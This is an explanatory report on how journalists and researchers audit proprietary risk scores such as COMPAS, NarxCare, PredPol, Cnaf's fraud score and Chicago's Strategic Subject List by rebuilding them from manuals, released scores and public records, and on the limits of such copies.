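# Auditing proprietary scores by rebuilding them from public data

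## What a proprietary score is, and what outsiders can see of it

A proprietary score is a number that a company or agency assigns to a person using a wholly or partly secret formula. Lenders use such scores to decide who gets a mortgage, insurers use them to set premiums, doctors and pharmacists use them to judge whether a patient might misuse opioids, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The people being scored can rarely check their scores, and the judges and doctors who rely on them often can't either.

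Some outsiders, such as journalists and research groups, respond by building their own version of the score. They use public records, manuals, official filings or released scores to write or train a formula that should behave like the secret one. The score under audit is the *target score*, building an outside version of it is a *reconstruction*, and the resulting formula is a *copy*.

### One score, from the file to the sentence

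COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of scores that American courts and corrections agencies use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Northpointe, a private company now called Equivant, first developed it in 1998.

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) works through the violent-crime score of a hypothetical 51-year-old man. He was first arrested at 33, has five past arrests for violent or weapons offences, and has no history of breaking the terms of supervision.

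The score begins with raw records. An officer fills in a questionnaire from the man's criminal file and from an interview with him. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, count 137 variables on the questionnaire, and Northpointe lists 28 items behind the violent score. Software then adds up related answers into subscales, so that nine items about past violence become one History of Violence number. Any single input to a score is a *feature*, and by this point the man has five of them, two ages and three subscales. The formula combines them in a weighted sum:

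raw score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

Northpointe set the size of each weight by how strongly the feature was associated with new offences against people in its own study data. The manual shows every weight only as "w", without its value.

The raw score, which ran from −4.06 to 1.85 in Northpointe's reference sample of 7,381 people, means little by itself. The software therefore ranks the man against a *norm group*, a reference population that the agency picks from a list of eight (male jail, female probation and so on), and reports which tenth of that group he falls into, from 1 to 10. The same raw score can give a different result at an agency that picked a different group. The man is in the top tenth for history of violence, but his age and late first arrest lower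 his score to 3. According to Northpointe, he would score 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16.

The *thresholds* come next. These are the scores above or below which people get different treatment. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, so it labels the older man low risk and the otherwise identical younger man high risk.

Finally, staff can override the computed risk. Northpointe expects them to disagree with it in about a tenth of cases and encourages them to override it when they do. Judges then decide how to use the score. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a man who had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge called Loomis "an individual who is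 at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record as well as the score. The judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, which an auditor could not have verified even with a perfect copy of the formula.

### Which stages are secret, and why

Outsiders can see the two ends of this chain fairly well, but little of the middle. Anyone can read Northpointe's manual, which gives the features, the form of the equation, the cut-points between tenths for one norm group, and the scores that count as high. Judges give their reasons in court. Rudin and colleagues could find out which questions feed which subscale but very little about how the answers turn into points, and nobody outside the company knows the weights.

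Loomis's report came with 21 questions and answers, so he could check whether the officer had correctly recorded his 12 earlier arrests, but he could not see how those arrests affected his score. A defense expert, David Thompson, testified that the trial court did not know which state's population the software had compared Loomis with.

Credit works in much the same way. In *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, Rieke, Bogen and Robinson describe a mortgage application in which data from the credit file goes into a scoring system. The score then goes, with the applicant's other papers, to a human analyst who makes the decision. They note that owners can also withhold the historical data used to fit the formula's weights.

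Owners most often give a commercial reason for keeping a score secret. Northpointe, for example, treats COMPAS as a trade secret. Rudin and colleagues, who are critics of COMPAS, fairly present the case for secrecy, which is that the score took years of sociological work and a company has less reason to do such work if it cannot protect it. They reply that simple published models, using little more than age and counts of past crimes, predict reoffending just as well, so the public gains nothing by accepting secrecy in exchange for the research. That seems a good answer for recidivism, where academics can get the data. It is weaker where the records are privately held, as with credit.

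Privacy is the other common reason for secrecy, since access to a system can expose the people whose data went into it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute between auditors who want more access and companies that cite privacy and trade secrets. It also notes that outsiders can reverse-engineer characteristics of a model just by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. To the owner, a successful audit by reconstruction therefore looks much like the leak that secrecy was meant to prevent.

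### What an auditor may hold

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) sorts outside audits by the data the auditor has: group totals, individual records with the system's outputs, or individual records without them. Being able to query the system and having its code are two further kinds of access that should be treated separately, because an auditor can learn things from each that records alone do not show.

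Group totals are the least information an auditor can work with. They usually come as a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the system's predictions for one group of people were right and how often they were wrong in each direction. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such tables for the tax administration's childcare-benefit fraud algorithm, but they still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. The totals come from official statistics or from the agency itself. An auditor cannot use them to build a copy of the score, because they contain no individual scores for the copy to reproduce.

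Records with scores are much richer, and outsiders usually get them through a public records request. The news organisation ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that the sheriff's office handed over the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and that ProPublica kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. The scores did not come with the full questionnaires. When Rudin and colleagues later added court data on probation, they could compute eight of the nine items on violence, three of the five on noncompliance, and none of the twelve on work and schooling.

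Those twelve items are *missing features*, which COMPAS uses but the auditors' data lack. They differ from *undisclosed features*, which are inputs the owner has never revealed. An auditor who knows that employment is in the formula can at least reason about its absence from the data. Another concern is *proxies*, features that carry information about something else. ProPublica reported that race is not among the COMPAS questions. But one question asks how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage, and Rudin and colleagues regard such questions as direct proxies for socioeconomic status.

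Records without scores are easier to find. For instance, the United States National Institute of Justice released data for a forecasting contest on more than 25,000 people who left prison on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, including whether they reoffended. People can also donate their own data. In Britain and the European Union, anyone may ask an organisation for the personal data it holds on them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, is based on data that drivers obtained this way. Some donated files contain only the data used to calculate scores, not the scores themselves.

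*Query access* is the ability to submit inputs of one's choice to the real system and see the resulting score. Cen and Alur stress in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that an auditor can use it to learn how an algorithm behaves under any condition they choose to test, but not what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice. With a formula like the one above, an auditor could enter the 51-year-old, then enter him again as 50 with everything else unchanged, and the difference between the two raw scores would be w₁. If the system returned only the 1-to-10 score, this comparison would only put bounds on the weight. Outsiders get query access mostly to services that are open to the public on the web, which do not include a court's risk score.

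Source code is harder to get than a manual, and it can be incomplete. Rieke and colleagues report that journalism students at the University of Maryland asked all 50 American states for documents and source code on the algorithms they use in criminal justice. Most states refused, though one released the code of a recidivism score. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) used part of the social network's codebase, but without the undisclosed configuration that goes with it. An auditor who has a scoring program without its weights learns about as much as one who has Northpointe's manual.

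An auditor who wants to know how a score treats different groups may learn more from another ten thousand records than from the score's code. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups, and tested how well a simulated auditor could estimate the gap with varying amounts of data, computing power and access to the model's internals. More data and computing power helped more than greater access. The models were artificial, with only five inputs, and access mattered most for a different task, catching a developer who submits false outputs. Still, the result fits what Zaccour and colleagues found on the Georgia parole data. With only 1,000 records, more than a tenth of their simulated audits of a slightly biased model identified the wrong race as disadvantaged.

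### Three routes to a copy

Let x be all the inputs to the owner's formula f, so the target score is s = f(x). Let z be the features the auditor has, which are usually fewer, and let y be what the person later did.

The first route is to find a published description of f and turn it into code. Descriptions appear in manuals, patents, and regulatory filings, such as those in which American insurers set out their rating rules, but they may be incomplete. The COMPAS manual gives the form of the equation but not the weights, although one of its examples offers a little information about them. If the 51-year-old's example uses the norm group whose cut-points Northpointe prints, a score of 3 means a raw score between −2.5 and −2.2, and a score of 8 means one between −1.2 and −1.0. Taking 26 years off the man's age and 17 off his age at first arrest moved him from a 3 to an 8, so 26w₁ + 17w₂ must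 lie roughly between 1.0 and 1.5. This constraint alone can't determine both weights, and it holds only if the software uses the published equation.

A second route requires released scores but no description of how they are calculated. The auditor trains a model g, called a *mimic model*, so that g(z) is as close as possible to s across the people in the records. The model learns to predict each defendant's COMPAS score without using any data on what the defendant did afterwards.

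When auditors have no scores to imitate, they sometimes train an *outcome model* instead, choosing a model h so that h(z) predicts the outcome y. It resembles the target score only to the extent that the owner also trained on outcomes, with similar features and similar people, and two models can predict rearrest equally well yet rate different people as high risk. Zaccour and colleagues also simulated this approach and found that, for audit samples of equal size, retrained models gave estimates of the racial gap about as reliable as those from the real model's outputs. But their simulated auditor knew the owner's model type and settings and drew on the same pool of records, advantages that few real outsiders have.

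In practice, auditors combine the routes. NarxCare is an opioid risk score that the company Bamboo Health supplies to prescription-monitoring programmes in more than 20 American states. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, built their features from Bamboo Health's public technical document, which is the first route. They had no weights or real NarxCare scores, so they trained their models on patient outcomes, which is the third. They could therefore compare their models' accuracy with the accuracy the company reports, but could not check whether any patient would have received the same score from their models as from NarxCare.

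### Two questions to keep apart

*Fidelity* is how closely a copy's outputs match the target score on a stated set of people. If COMPAS gives the 51-year-old a 3, a faithful copy also gives him a 3, or something very near it.

Outsiders can check whether the 3 is any good without a copy of the formula. They need to find out whether people with that score go on to commit few violent crimes, and whether this holds equally for black and white defendants. ProPublica took the real scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County and looked up which of them faced new charges in the following two years. This is an *outcome audit*, which compares real scores or decisions with what happened to people, without examining the formula. A *replication audit* draws its conclusions from a copy, as Rudin and colleagues did when they inferred from a partial reconstruction how COMPAS treats age.

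A copy may reproduce a bad score perfectly, including its errors. A copy may also predict rearrest better than COMPAS does while giving half the defendants a different number. That makes it a poor copy despite its better predictions, and any unfairness an auditor finds in it may not be present in COMPAS.

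## Rebuilding a score from its published description

To turn a published description into a copy, an auditor first gathers the documents that describe the score and notes which version each one covers. Next, the auditor goes through the calculation line by line, lists every point where two programmers could follow the same text and write different code, and chooses a reading for each. It helps to record the alternatives too, so the auditor can later test whether they change the conclusions. Then the auditor writes the code, runs it on whatever records are available, and compares the results with real scores for the same people. Auditors often can't make this comparison because they have no real scores.

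### From a manual to working code

The opioid risk software NarxCare gives doctors two kinds of score. *Narx Scores* rank a patient's exposure to narcotics, sedatives and stimulants against that of other patients in the same state. The *Overdose Risk Score* estimates the risk of an accidental overdose death. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023), which Idaho publishes on a state website, includes a worked example of a narcotic score.

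In the 60 days before the calculation, the sample patient saw six prescribers, used four pharmacies, and received opioids equivalent to 1,640 milligrams of morphine. The software calculates the same three figures over three longer periods and converts each figure into a reference value from 0 to 99. It then averages each factor's values across the four periods and gives each factor a weight.

| Factor | 60 days | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | Average | Weight |
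|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 85 | 76 | 84 | 64 | 77 | 1 |
| Pharmacies | 78 | 56 | 62 | 49 | 61 | 1 |
| Opioid dose | 74 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 84 | 3 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overlapping prescriptions | 41 | 70 | 64 | 52 | 57 | 2 |

weighted average = (77 + 61 + 3 × 84 + 0 + 2 × 57) / 8 = 63

The patient has two active narcotic prescriptions, so the software puts a 2 on the end and reports a score of 632.

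All of this is easy to code except converting 1,640 milligrams to 74. The software looks the dose up in a reference table based on everyone in that state's prescription-monitoring programme, so the value is roughly a percentile. Bamboo Health prints sample tables for prescribers but none for dose. If its examples all use the same 60-day dose table, they give four points on it: 160, 1,050, 1,640 and 4,800 milligrams correspond to 20, 65, 74 and 90. An auditor could draw a curve through those points, or calculate the percentiles directly from a whole state's records. Errors here matter because opioid dose has three-eighths of the weight. If the auditor's dose values were all 8 too high, the sample patient would score 662.

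The manual has smaller ambiguities as well. In one place Bamboo Health lists the four periods as 2 months, 6 months, 180 days and 365 days, but 6 months and 180 days are practically the same, and the worked example goes back two years. An auditor would sensibly follow the example, since its arithmetic works, but would still be guessing which periods the software uses. In another example, a woman who takes only sedatives has a narcotic score of 30. Bamboo Health says this is deliberate, to alert doctors to the danger of combining sedatives with narcotics, but doesn't say whether the 30 comes from the ordinary weighted average, which includes sedative dose, or from a separate rule. A few real scores for patients like her would probably settle the question.

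### The NarxCare replication

Wang and colleagues also tried to rebuild the Overdose Risk Score, though Bamboo Health discloses less about it. The score comes from a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Bamboo Health fitted it to data on more than 5,000 people who had died of accidental overdoses and 500,000 patients who had not, all from one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016. The manual lists nine features in order of importance. Opioid dose over the past year comes first, with 25 to 30% of the weight, and the last three have less than 1%. The manual omits the coefficients and the method for converting the probability into a three-digit score.

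The researchers therefore trained models to predict patient outcomes, but they did not have the outcome that Bamboo Health had used. Their California prescription records, about 33 million observations from 2010 to 2023, contain no diagnoses or overdose deaths, so they predicted whether a patient received medication for opioid addiction as a stand-in. Their second dataset, about 1.6 million observations from insurance claims, includes diagnoses, so there they predicted recorded harms from opioids. They tried logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and several kinds of neural network, and added features such as age, sex and neighbourhood income.

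Wang and colleagues mainly compared *precision*, the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Bamboo Health reports 75% for the original, while the copies ranged from 1% to 32%. On the F1 score, which combines precision with *recall* (the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags), the copies scored 0.02 to 0.39, against 0.65 for the original. Wang and colleagues conclude that no reasonable reconstruction from the published features comes close to the company's benchmarks.

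The gap in precision is much less damning than it looks, because precision depends on how common the outcome is. Let p be the share of people who have the outcome, r the recall, and c the *specificity*, the share of people without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. Then

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

Bamboo Health reports a recall of 57% and a specificity of 81%. Those figures give a precision of 75% only if half the people in the test died, so the company must have calculated precision as though they had. Its own table of results supports this, since even in the highest band, scores from 800 to 999, only 32 of 224 people died of an overdose.

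The outcome is much rarer in real patient populations. About 1% of the California patients had it, and a model with Bamboo Health's recall and specificity would have a precision of about 3% there. In the insurance data, which had one positive case for every eight negative ones, its precision would be about 27%, lower than the best copy's. Recall and specificity do not depend on p in this way, and on these measures the copies came closer to the original. The plain logistic regressions had a recall of 60% and a specificity of about 71% in California, and 55% and 75% in the insurance data. The copies look somewhat worse than the original, but most of the gap in precision comes from the make-up of the test data.

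The copies also lack some of Bamboo Health's nine disclosed inputs. Two of the nine measure sedative dose, and neither is among the core features that Wang and colleagues describe. The insurance copy also lacks the second most important input, because its data do not identify pharmacies. The California copy therefore has seven of the nine inputs and the insurance copy has six.

The study does not break down its results by patient group, so it cannot show whether NarxCare disadvantages some groups. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* reviews small studies of how well the real overdose scores predict outcomes, and reports that no one had analysed those scores by group.

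Bamboo Health does not appear to have replied publicly to the paper. It also did not comment on an earlier petition to the US Food and Drug Administration, though *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* notes that the company has defended the software as an important clinical tool. Bamboo Health warns doctors in its manual not to use any score as the sole reason to give or refuse medication.

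The team had no NarxCare scores and none of the company's data, but others have already overstated its result. Fernandes, in the university summary *Dr. Sherry Wang's Research Raises Questions*, writes that the team used NarxCare's own data and "could not match its outputs."

### What a failure to reproduce can mean

Auditors will be most interested in the possible explanation that the owner left something out of the description. Wang and colleagues suggest undisclosed features or undocumented processing. They also suggest *data leakage*, in which information about the outcome gets into the training data and makes a model look more accurate than it is. With leakage, the description could be complete while the company's accuracy figures are wrong.

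The owner may also have changed the score since writing the description. Bamboo Health has been developing a second version of the Overdose Risk Score since 2021, with different variables and weights, and some users already had access to it when the manual appeared. An auditor who compared a copy of version 1 with scores from version 2 would find differences even if the copy were perfect. A version change can't explain the result here, since both the features and the benchmarks come from version 1.

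Different data are a more likely cause. Bamboo Health retested version 1 on a second state's records from 2017 to 2023, and precision fell from 75% to 52%, so even the owner did not reproduce its benchmark on new data. The company points to changes in prescribing. Medications for addiction count towards a patient's opioid dose, and the share of overdose victims who had received them rose from 7% in the original data to 23% in the later data. The California copy also predicts a different outcome from the original, who receives treatment instead of who dies. Some clinics' methadone may be missing from the state's records, in which case some treated patients count as untreated.

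Finally, the auditor may have made a mistake. A worked example is an easy way to catch one. If a program for the narcotic score does not return 632 for Bamboo Health's sample patient, it has a bug or a wrong table. The manual has no such example for the Overdose Risk Score. Without one, or real scores for at least a few patients, outsiders can't tell a coding error from a secret step in the formula. The missing sedative features also count as an auditor's mistake, though nobody knows how much difference they made.

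### A complete formula with the wrong data

PredPol was software that forecast where crimes would happen so that police could patrol there. Its makers published the algorithm, so Kristian Lum and William Isaac had a formula to work with when they tested it in 2016. They describe the work in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary on the website of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG).

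The algorithm is adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into squares, and the expected rate of crime in a square at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate and the tᵢ are the times of earlier recorded crimes in it. Each earlier crime raises the expected rate by an amount that depends on θ, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Police would patrol the squares with the highest rates.

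Lum and Isaac gave the algorithm Oakland's 2010 drug crime records, used it to predict 2011, and compared the predictions with a map of drug use estimated from survey data. The crime records were already very uneven, with 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than elsewhere, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods (The Markup, 2021), although surveys find that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. In a second experiment, Lum and Isaac looked at what would happen if the extra patrols led police to record more crime in the chosen squares and the algorithm then learned from those records.

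PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, Brian MacDonald of PredPol said the company left it out because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This objection is serious because the formula uses only recorded crimes. Its map therefore largely follows the records it receives, and a map based on car thefts could look quite different. Lum and Isaac have answered a different objection, that PredPol learns from crime reports and not from arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, they explain that their data were a version of the police department's crime reports and that the article had simplified the wording, but this does not answer the objection about drug crime.

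PredPol's founders also ran their own study using data from Los Angeles (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). It found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts had chosen where to patrol. This is some evidence that the software did not worsen racial disparities in arrests there, but it does not show that either set of patrols was fair, since the analysts may have relied on the same uneven records as the software.

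As The Markup points out, Lum and Isaac used no actual PredPol predictions, so we don't know how faithful their copy was. Their map might have agreed with the company's in nearly every square, or in only half of them. This can't be determined from the published formula alone, because the map also depends on choices such as the size of the squares, how many past months of crime to include, and how many squares to flag. To measure fidelity, an auditor has to compare the copy's outputs with the original's for the same place and day, since checking the map against later crimes would only test its accuracy.

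Lum and Isaac showed that if a department gives this kind of formula records that reflect heavy policing of certain neighbourhoods, the formula will send officers back to those neighbourhoods. That is a good reason to ask any vendor what data it uses, but it is not evidence of where PredPol sent officers in any particular city.

### Real code from an old version

Cnaf, France's national family benefits agency, gives each recipient a monthly score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it has overpaid them, and its inspectors use high scores to choose whom to check. In 2021 this led to 254,158 checks, on about 1.9% of recipient households. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net had real code for this score, although it is often described as having rebuilt it.

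In a records request, La Quadrature du Net (2022) asked for details of the algorithm because Cnaf had published almost nothing about its variables and weights. Cnaf refused, but in December 2022 France's commission on access to administrative documents advised that the agency could release earlier versions in full. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2024), a court filing, the group received partial code in March 2023 for a version used from 2010 to 2014 and another used from 2014 until 2019 or 2020. Cnaf withheld some variables from the second because they might still be in use, and it refused to release the 2018 version then in force.

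Other accounts leave out some of this. La Quadrature du Net's campaign page, *CAF*, describes the release only as the source code of the two versions. *Algorithme CNAF*, a memo by the trade union CGT Finances, attributes the release to court proceedings, but La Quadrature filed its lawsuit more than a year after it received the code.

The score is a logistic regression, like NarxCare's. A member's question on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes the arithmetic. The software adds up coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 and converts the total into the final score:

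score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Adding 0.89 to the total multiplies the odds by about 2.4, so a recipient with a score of 0.10 would move to about 0.21.

La Quadrature du Net had no recipients' files to run through the code, so it invented typical recipients and scored them. Single parents and people going through difficult periods got higher scores. Having a low income, being unemployed, receiving minimum benefits and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score. Working while receiving a disability benefit had one of the strongest effects.

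Invented profiles suit this kind of formula well. If two profiles differ in a single trait, every other term is the same for both, including those Cnaf withheld, so the difference between their totals is exactly what it would be in the real code. The scores themselves are less reliable, because the withheld terms could move both profiles above or below the level that draws inspectors' attention. Realistic changes also tend to affect several variables at once, some of which may have been withheld. For example, someone who separates from a partner may also start receiving different benefits.

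Profiles also can't show how many real people resemble them, so the group used a study in which Cnaf's own statisticians compared the highest 5% of scores with all recipients in 2024. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), people on minimum income, housing and single-parent benefits were over-represented in that top 5%. Cnaf disputed the study's reliability in court. It also argued that the targeting reaches poorer households more often "par construction" (by design), but reaches households with no income less often.

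Cnaf publicly defends the score by saying that it plays a small part. Its *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) reports that score-based checks made up under 1% of the agency's 31.5 million checks in 2024, and stresses that a human inspector makes the decision. But most of those 31.5 million checks were automatic comparisons of data. Score-based checks made up 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks in which inspectors examined documents or met the recipient. Inspectors also check almost every file in the top 1% of scores, according to minutes of the agency's ethics committee quoted by La Quadrature du Net.

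The weakest step in the group's argument was its 2024 claim to the court that the old code made it possible to understand how the current version worked. At the time, this was an inference. Cnaf has since released the 2018 weights, and its *Modèle DMDE 2018* supports the group's claim about single parents. Being a single parent multiplied the odds by 1.7 compared with being in a couple with children.

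In January 2026, before the group could check this, Cnaf replaced the 2018 version with a new model whose code and coefficients anyone can download (Cnaf, 2026). The new model still uses income and benefit amounts but leaves out gender, place of residence and how often people log in to their accounts. The group's findings about poor neighbourhoods therefore describe the old formula.

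## Training a copy on scores that have been released

When an agency releases people's scores but not the formula, an auditor can train a mimic model to reproduce the scores. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) also train an outcome model on the same people and look for places where the two models disagree. Their method assumes the auditor has each person's score, some or all of the features, and a record of what the person later did, but cannot query the formula. It adapts *distillation*, an older engineering technique in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one from its outputs, by using the secret formula in place of the large model.

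### Two models of the same people

The auditor first trains the mimic model g. For n people with scores sᵢ and available features zᵢ, training looks for the g with the smallest average squared error:

(1/n) Σ (sᵢ − g(zᵢ))²

Because of the squaring, one miss of four points costs as much as sixteen misses of one point.

Next, the auditor trains an outcome model on the same people and features. Tan and colleagues gave both models the same additive form:

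prediction = b₀ + Σ bⱼ(zⱼ) + Σ bⱼₖ(zⱼ, zₖ)

Each bⱼ is a curve. The curve for age, for example, shows how much each age adds to or subtracts from the prediction. The last term covers pairs of features, so age can matter more for men than for women. In the mimic model the total is a score, and in the outcome model it is the log odds of the outcome. Software builds the curves from many small decision trees, so they can bend or jump wherever the data do.

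Because both models are additive, the auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's. There is no obvious way to do this with two random forests or neural networks. Suppose the mimic model's curve is at −0.2 for age 19 and the outcome model's is at +0.5, both in log odds. The gap of −0.7 means the score treats 19-year-olds as though their odds of reoffending were about half what their actual outcomes suggest, with other features equal.

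The subtraction only works if both curves use the same units. In Chicago's police data, the share of people later involved in a shooting barely changes for scores below 350 and then climbs steeply, so a 50-point difference means much more near the top of the scale than at the bottom. Tan and colleagues suggest that the owner may have stretched parts of the scale, or that the people in the audit differ from those the owner trained on. For two of their four scores, they fitted a rising curve to convert the scores into log odds, then trained the mimic model on the converted scores. The other two didn't need converting because they already had a roughly straight-line relationship with outcomes.

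If a score overstates everyone's risk, this conversion removes the overstatement before the comparison begins. The method can therefore detect that a score weighs one feature too heavily compared with the others, but not that the score is too high for everyone.

To separate real gaps from noise, Tan and colleagues retrained both models on many random splits of the data and calculated a 95% interval for each gap. The intervals are deliberately wide, but each applies to a single value, such as age 50. An auditor who checks sixty ages could still find a few gaps that arose by chance.

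### Two scores with known answers

Tan and colleagues tested the method on two scores whose workings they knew at least partly. The first estimates whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points if the officer saw a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The researchers calculated this score for 126,457 stops from 2012 and trained a mimic model on the results, using 40 features. The model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other features zero weight. The test was easy because the formula is a plain sum and the data contained all its inputs, and an ordinary linear regression did equally well.

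Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* was a more realistic one. The list scored people from 0 to 500 on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. After a legal dispute with the *Chicago Sun-Times*, the police released scores and features for 398,684 people with their names removed. According to the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* data page, the formula used eight features:

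- age at the latest arrest
- times the person had been shot
- times the person had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for narcotics
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- gang affiliation
- the trend in the person's recent criminal activity

The file also contained eight features that police said the formula did not use, including race and sex. Tan and colleagues trained a mimic model on these and the eight features that police said the formula did use. The mimic model's curves rose and fell for the features police said they used and stayed flat for the other eight. The outcome model did use those other eight, so they carried some information about shootings that the score did not use.

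The police supplied the eight features treated as the known answer in this test, and they could have been wrong about their own software. However, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the same eight features for the fifth version of the score, and its investigators interviewed the score's developer. That version covered 398,684 people, the same number as the released file, so the list almost certainly applies to the released data.

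We can learn less from the copy about what the features mean. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, analysed the same file for the research group Upturn and found that age accounts for about 89% of the variation in scores. The trend feature, which runs from −8.2 to 7.3, also has a strong influence, but the police never explained how they calculated it. The copy can show how many points each trend value adds, but not what a person would have to do to change that value. The arrest columns are also hard to interpret. Posadas counted 133,474 people with no arrests, although the Chicago Office of Inspector General reports that police scored only people arrested in the previous four years. Perhaps the columns leave out some kinds of arrest.

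A flat curve for race means only that the score adds no points for race once the other features are accounted for. Tan and colleagues suggest that it also indicates whether a score that doesn't use race is racially biased, which seems too strong. If police arrest one group more often for narcotics, the difference enters the scores through the narcotics curve, and the race curve stays flat.

The police declined to release the algorithm itself because they considered the technology proprietary, according to a *New York Times* article reposted by the AI Incident Database. They may not have had a copy, since the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model and calculated the scores. The inspector general found that the police still had not received the model by August 2019, shortly before they ended the programme.

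### How far off the copies were

Tan and colleagues also used ProPublica's Broward County data to copy COMPAS, and they copied the grades that the online lender Lending Club gave to loans issued between 2007 and 2011. The table gives each copy's root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) in the units of the original score.

| Score | Scale | Linear model | Additive model | Additive model with pairs | Random forest |
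|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Stop-and-frisk | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

An error of 17 points on Chicago's scale is small, but it matters for people close to 250, the score at which police said they began to pay closer attention. The random forest did noticeably better on Chicago's scores, so the real formula probably combines some features in ways that an additive model with pairwise interactions can't represent.

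The COMPAS copy is much worse. Its error of two points is enough to move a defendant from low risk (a 4) to medium (a 6). If defendants were spread evenly over the ten scores, giving everyone a 5.5 would produce an error of about 2.9, so the copy's error would be only about 30% lower.

More flexible models did not help, which suggests that the additive form is not the problem. The sample had fewer than 7,000 people, so Tan and colleagues also checked whether more data would help. They found another 3,000 people who had COMPAS scores but no outcome data. Adding them to the mimic model's training data reduced the error from 2.00 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it to just 2.1. The most likely remaining explanation is that the data lack some of what COMPAS uses, and a statistical test that Tan and colleagues devised for missing features supports this. Gallagher (2017) reports in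 *New Research Aims to Solve the Problem of AI Bias* that the mimic model had race, age, sex, the seriousness of the charge, the number of prior convictions and the length of any earlier prison stay. COMPAS also uses answers about work, schooling and past noncompliance.

### What a gap between the two models suggests

Both models have the same form and learn from the same people and features. A gap between their curves therefore probably reflects a real difference between how the score treats a feature and how that feature relates to outcomes, provided the mimic model is faithful and the outcome model is accurate. The two COMPAS curves for number of prior offences nearly coincide, which Tan and colleagues take as a sign that the mimic model is faithful in general. This is only mildly reassuring, given the mimic model's error of two points.

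Compared with actual reoffending, the COMPAS mimic model overestimates risk for women and for Black defendants, and underestimates it for men and for white defendants. The racial difference is part of a longer dispute over COMPAS. The mimic and outcome models' age curves match between 20 and 70 but diverge at younger and older ages. At 18 and 19, the mimic model assigns low risk, while the outcome model assigns its highest.

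Tan and colleagues offer several explanations for such gaps and do not claim to know which is right. One is a shortage of data, since only 3% of the people were aged 18 to 20 and only 0.5%, fewer than 35 people, were over 70. Another is that the owner may have kept the formula simple for unusual cases. This could explain the gap among the over-70s, where actual reoffending is hard to estimate and the mimic model's curve has much less uncertainty than the outcome model's.

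For the teenagers, they suggest that COMPAS may handle combinations of features badly. In the data, being very young interacts strongly with sex, the seriousness of the charge and length of stay. A formula that can't express those combinations might have to lower the risk scores of all very young people instead. They also suggest that COMPAS uses features that interact with age but are missing from the data.

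Northpointe's manual gives some reason to think that missing features explain the low values at ages 18 and 19. In its published equation for violent risk, being younger always raises the raw score. If the score that Tan and colleagues copied works similarly, the low values must come from something else that differs at those ages. One candidate is a history of breaking the terms of supervision, which an 18-year-old has had little time to build up. The mimic model lacks this feature, so it would attribute the low scores to age. An auditor who took the age curve literally would then report that COMPAS lowers teenagers' scores because of their age, when the formula raises them.

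Tan and colleagues point out that past discrimination against Black Americans may have affected the reoffending records used as outcomes. If police are more likely to arrest one group for the same behaviour, an outcome model will overstate that group's risk, and comparing it with a score that has the same bias will show no gap.

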